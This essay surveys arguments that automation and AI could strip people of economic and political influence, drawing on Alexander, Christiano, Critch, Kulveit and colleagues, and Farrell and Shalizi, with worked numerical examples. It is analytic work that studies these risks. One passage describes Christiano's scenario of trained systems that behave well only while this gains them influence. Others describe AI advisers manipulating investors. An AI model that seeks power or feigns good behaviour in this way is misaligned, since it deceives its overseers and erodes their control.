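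Alexander's examples, such as overfishing, are traps in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off. Suppose a boat gains $100 a week by taking more than its share of fish and costs the other boats a total of $500. If every boat does this, each gains $100 and loses $500, but no captain can do better by stopping alone.

A reply on the blog Nintil, *slaying alexanders moloch*, argues that niceness can win if people are only 95 percent selfish. If this means that a captain counts a dollar lost by others as five cents of his own, he would weigh his $100 gain against $25 for the $500 that others lose, and go on overfishing. He would stop only if the damage to others exceeded $2,000, or twenty times his gain. A little kindness would therefore end only the traps in which the harm to others far exceeds the gain. Competition may also drive out the kinder captains, since one who holds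 back may have to sell his boat to one who doesn't.

The pressures behind the trap apply to AI agents as well as people. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* notes that the researchers El and Zou borrowed the name for a paper on such agents. Alexander hoped for a superintelligence with human values that could end such competition for good. Farrell and Shalizi see a similar problem but would rather set one inhuman system against another.

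### An economy without customers

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander imagines a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and the customer, a mother, wants a car to take her child to football practice. The firm replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software, and each change raises profits. Then an automated fund buys the firm, which now sells batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. The economy keeps growing by every usual measure, but hardly any of the growth benefits people.

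In the simplest version, one firm turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to produce steel. To take invented figures, if a robot needs 10 tonnes of steel and yields 12 tonnes before it wears out, each generation of robots can be 1.2 times as large as the last, and fifty generations multiply their number about 9,100 times. If it yields only 9 tonnes, each generation is smaller than the last, and production eventually stops unless someone outside the loop pays for it. A real economy needs thousands of inputs, and Alexander admits he doesn't know whether one could form such a loop.

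He also gives a reason to think it wouldn't. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones to companies that sell to people, and so on. A loop that serves nobody would therefore arise only by accident or because somebody rich paid for it. People also own the first companies, which should make them the "stockholders of last resort", although he adds "(is this right?)".

He still worries that small errors compound across many layers of suppliers. If each of a hundred layers passes on 99 percent of what its customer wants, 37 percent is left at the end. At 95 percent per layer, less than 1 percent is left. But a truck company whose batteries don't fit will complain or buy from someone else, so only errors that no paying customer notices can accumulate.

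One of Alexander's readers objected that nobody can automate consumers, because there are seven billion of them. But a market responds to spending, and seven billion people without an income would have little effect on what it produced. Alexander didn't expect this future anyway, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory and change everything before an economy could form around it.

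### Measurable goals and the production web

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, expects AI to spread through the economy before disaster strikes. In *What failure looks like* (2019) he describes two kinds of failure. The first comes from trial and error, which works well only for goals that people can measure quickly. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between people's ability to achieve easily measured goals, such as reducing reported crimes, and their ability to achieve harder-to-measure ones, such as preventing crime.

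Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, of which victims report 600. One policing system prevents 100 burglaries, and reports fall to 540. Another prevents none but makes reporting so tedious that victims report only 400. A search for the system with the fewest reports will choose the second. Officials can notice this and find a better measure, and Christiano expects such repairs to work until the systems become so complicated that finding good measures also requires trial and error. People may never all agree at any one time that something has gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer.

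In Christiano's second kind of failure, training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as doing so gains them more influence. A war or a cyberattack could then start a series of breakdowns from which people don't recover. This failure depends on machines having aims of their own, as Bostrom's argument does. Farrell and Shalizi could deny that models are agents and still accept the first kind of failure, because it requires only a bad measure and a powerful search.

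In his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, describes scenarios in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause. Robust agent-agnostic processes are "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts", according to a passage that Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group* quotes. His examples include wars and economies. In an economy, if one manager refuses to automate a factory, the business goes to a manager who will.

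Critch's main story is about a "production web", in which companies automate their internal work to act faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because suppliers run by people take too long to answer. Eventually these companies can supply one another with everything they need. They no longer depend on human workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect people from pollution or from losing the resources people need to live. In 2024 Critch said he believed there was a 50 percent chance of extinction through some such gradual loss of control, and that the loss would most likely occur between 2030 and 2040.

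An automated company that faithfully served its shareholders could join this web and be as efficient as the others. Its shareholders need clean air, so it isn't obvious why the company would poison them. The reason must be that a company that pays for clean air loses business to one that doesn't. But that is an ordinary pollution problem, of a kind governments have often reduced, so the story also needs an explanation of why governments would fail.

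### How people could lose influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) try to supply that explanation. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people to function. In the United States, consumers account for around 70 percent of spending, and about 60 percent of output goes to labour. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people is probably the more important safeguard, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

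AI could remove the need for people. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and a government may worry about falling behind a rival state. Expectations add to the pressure, because if students think that machines will soon do a job, fewer of them train for it, and employers then need the machines. In a simplified model that the paper adapts from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before it is complete. Rising wages in the early years would therefore not be evidence against the theory.

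Culture has also depended on people to believe ideas and pass them on. This limits the harm an ideology can do, because one that destroys all its followers dies with them. If machines can write, select and repeat ideas among themselves, that limit disappears. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", the emotional character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and now a few lines of prompting can make models from other companies behave like Sydney. The example is rather weak, because Sydney spread mainly through people who found it fascinating.

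States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him, and he is restrained by the fact that police have relatives among the people they are supposed to control. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken this restraint while automated firms replaced the taxpayers.

According to the paper, the influence these systems have on each other can do harm as easily as it can correct problems, as when tobacco companies used their profits to sway both governments and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If the state taxes automated firms and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they then depend on a government that no longer needs them.

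*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the scenario to a shorter chain in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford to live. A generous income from the state would prevent this, but it would not by itself give people a say in what the state did next. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich and comfortable but decide very little, from absolute disempowerment, in which machines outbid them for land and energy and they struggle to survive. Only the second is likely to end in extinction, and they explain how the first might happen in much more detail than how it would lead to the second.

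### A government that lives on automated firms

A hypothetical country shows what changes when the state no longer needs workers. It taxes wages and profits at 30 percent and is considering a school programme that would cost 30 a year and eventually raise wages by a fifth.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 150 |
| Profits | 400 | 2,850 |
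| Tax revenue | 300 | 900 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Extra revenue from the school programme | 36 | 9 |

Before automation, even a ruler who cared only about money would pay for the schools, because they bring in 36 for every 30 he spends. After automation, they lose him 21 a year. Automation also weakens strikes. A general strike used to stop nearly all production, including the part that yields profits. If the machines can run without the strikers, it costs the state about 5 percent of its revenue.

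The same ruler now has three times as much revenue, so the programme would take about 3 percent of it, down from 10 percent. Automation has made it easier for the state to look after its people but has removed a selfish reason for doing so. Which effect matters more depends on who holds office and whether anyone can remove them.

Countries that live on oil, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest existing comparison. According to research cited by Kulveit and colleagues, citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues credit the need for educated workers and the rule of law with helping to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations.

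Some oil monarchies give their citizens free health care and secure jobs but little political power, which is close to what the paper means by relative disempowerment. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of a state's revenue, though one country can't prove much. A fully automated state would strain those institutions more, because it wouldn't need the human officials and soldiers that even the richest oil state still needs.

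### Owners, voters and loyal machines

People who don't work can still have power if they own things. Courts protect the property of many shareholders who never visit the companies that pay them dividends. Christiano doubts that this would last. He imagines investors who "own" ever more profitable companies but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is having an effect. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and lost its power to entrepreneurs. The example is less alarming than it sounds, since most aristocrats stayed comfortable and the people who overtook them were human.

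People's share of capital can also shrink without theft. Suppose people own half of all capital, and automated funds that belong to nobody own the other half. Both earn 10 percent a year, but people spend three percentage points of that return while the funds reinvest everything. With continuous compounding, after 50 years people are about 33 times richer, but their share has fallen from 50 percent to 18 percent. After a century it is below 5 percent. This can happen only if the law allows funds without human owners, so ownership is a good safeguard for as long as people control the law. One of the paper's proposals is to restrict what AI systems may own.

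People don't need a job to vote, either. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians in most democracies are careful not to offend them. Their example is encouraging but limited, because governments still need other people, many of whom are pensioners' children. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue while officials relied on AI to write and interpret the laws. That would weaken voters' control, but they could still dismiss a government that let them go hungry.

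Loyal AI might help them use that power. An assistant that acted in its user's interests could read a long bill, explain who would gain from it and warn about manipulation. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their remedies, even though they believe society could drift away from human interests while each AI system followed its instructions. These ideas are compatible because a loyal system helps its company win a race that all the companies might prefer to call off, but might also make the race easier to call off, since machines could negotiate for millions of people with little effort. It would be less useful to someone with nothing to bargain with.

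### Resistance and reversal

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the feedback in this scenario only makes matters worse, as though people would watch their own decline without organising against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and film and television writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so a loss of influence might not be the same everywhere.

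He is right that the paper says little about open conflict, but it does discuss whether people would notice and coordinate, and argues that the firms and governments which benefit would use their growing power to prevent this. The historical cases don't clearly favour Jedlička either. The machine-breakers lost, and he concedes that their direct effect was often short-lived. The writers had more leverage because studios still needed scripts from them. Resistance is probably most effective early, while employers and governments have something to lose, which is a reason not to rely on reversing the process later.

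A country that held back would also lose economic growth, and how much depends on how fast automation makes other economies grow. If restraint reduced growth by one percentage point a year, the country's economy would be about a quarter smaller after 30 years than it would otherwise have been, which many voters might accept. If it reduced growth by ten points a year, the economy would be about 95 percent smaller, and the country might struggle to defend itself. The claim that competition forces everyone to automate is therefore much stronger if AI causes explosive growth than if it spreads gradually, as electricity did.

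Jedlička thinks society could split between people whose living depends on AI and people whom it has pushed aside, and that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before such AI exists. He calls that upheaval a "social singularity". If he is right, a quiet, universal decline is less likely, but a violent struggle is also possible.

### Whether machines can do the work of officials

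All these scenarios assume that a state could run without its officials. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier argue in a 2025 paper that AGI, by which they mean AI that matches or exceeds human decision-making in every domain, would make this possible. Farrell and Shalizi describe and criticise their argument in the 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Both sides start from Herbert Simon's idea that organisations exist because one person can attend to only so much. Orders lose detail as they pass down through an organisation's layers, and information gets lost on its way up. Bullock and his co-authors propose two ways for AGI to reduce these losses. A single vast system could handle every task through one interface, splitting problems up and solving the parts at the same time. Alternatively, many separate agents could apply clear rules without emotion, which would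 make decisions in similar cases more predictable. They accept that such a state might be inscrutable and leave its citizens less free, a danger Kulveit and colleagues would recognise.

Farrell and Shalizi reply that much of officials' work is choosing between goals that have no common measure. During the Depression, the American agency that created public jobs had to help the unemployed immediately and also stimulate the economy, and these aims called for different projects. Here is an invented version with scores from 0 to 100.

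| Project | Immediate help for the unemployed | Lasting boost to the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Road repairs | 100 | 20 |
| Schools | 60 | 60 |
| Dam | 10 | 100 |

If w is the weight on immediate help and 1 − w the weight on the lasting boost, the roads score 20 + 80w, the schools 60 and the dam 100 − 90w. The dam scores highest if w is below about 0.44, the roads if it is above 0.5, and the schools in between. A computer can work this out at once, but it can't work out what w should be from any amount of data about roads or dams. This is the point of the computer scientist Benjamin Recht's remark, which the essay quotes, that "you can't optimize a trade-off".

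This is correct, and it means that AGI can't take the politics out of government. But human officials don't know the right value of w either. They settle on a tolerable value and adjust it when people complain, and a machine could also produce an answer that people tolerated. Farrell and Shalizi object that nobody would have a general way to measure whether the machine was choosing well. Without one, it would also be hard to show that a ministry had become worse after replacing its staff. Their point therefore explains how a government might hand such choices to a machine and not discover that this was a mistake.

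Their case is stronger on where the value of w comes from. Officials at every level revise goals as they learn what is practical, and departments adjust to one another without orders from above. A clerk who meets a strange case may realise that the rule was badly written, while an algorithm may apply it with great confidence because its training rewarded good average performance. The political scientist Daniel Berliner similarly argues that using AI to summarise public comments on a proposed policy can identify the common themes but may miss the one letter that describes a problem nobody had thought of.

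### Subordinates and their statistics

Bullock and his co-authors expect AGI to strengthen whoever is at the top. Farrell and Shalizi doubt this because subordinates are good at deceiving their superiors. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, and those officials learned to adjust the figures, so the leaders looked for other measures. If the leaders use a language model to assess each province, the officials can have their staff write internal documents designed to produce a favorable assessment.

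Authoritarian governments also have difficulty using AI to predict unrest. The system has to learn from records of past unrest, but repression stops people from showing what they think, so the records leave out much of the discontent the government most wants to detect. The same governments might use models to work out how party doctrine applies to every factory and office. That could keep officials in line, but the model might give different answers to slightly different questions or play down facts that don't fit the doctrine.

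Farrell and Shalizi expect language models to be very useful to officials. The branches of the American armed forces use so many terms that the Department of Defense has a programme to standardise them, and models are good at translating between them. Even translation could cause trouble if two branches used different words because they did things differently. Models could also connect a file in Nebraska with statistics from Florida when nobody had thought to compare them. Farrell and Shalizi cautiously predict that bureaucracies with AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics expect.

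This bet counts against the picture of a ruler with a perfectly obedient machine, but much less against gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require anyone to be in control. Christiano imagines leaders who discover that the institutions under them no longer follow their orders. A government full of opaque systems, each of which somebody has learned to game, might reach that point without any power-seeking machine. Farrell and Shalizi, by contrast, expect the people inside such a government to keep fighting over the new systems and bending them to their own purposes, which would preserve a good deal of human influence, although not always the influence of ordinary citizens.

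### What firms and agencies could show

Much of Farrell and Shalizi's evidence comes from human bureaucracies and older algorithms, and they say they aren't trying to test their approach against the AGI view. A government could run a fairly simple test by having a model assess some districts from their paperwork for several years and sending human inspectors, unannounced, to a random sample. If the model's assessments became less accurate as local officials learned how it worked, Farrell and Shalizi would be right about gaming. If the assessments stayed accurate, and the model also handled unusual cases as well as experienced staff did, that would favour Bullock and his co-authors.

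Gradual Disempowerment, by contrast, predicts that organisations will keep automating even when this leaves the people they serve worse off. An agency might keep a system that mistreats claimants because it is cheap, or because nobody left on the staff could do the job without it. If companies that keep people in charge of major decisions do just as well over several years as similar companies that don't, the competitive pressure to automate is weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

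They also propose tracking AI's share of output, separately from labour and other capital, and the share of large corporate decisions that AI systems make. Increases would show that people are delegating more, but people might do so willingly and might be able to reverse it. Researchers would therefore also have to record how often boards overrule the systems and what happens to the companies that do. For states, the decisive evidence would come from a democracy that began to draw most of its revenue from automated firms after its institutions had formed. No such country exists yet.
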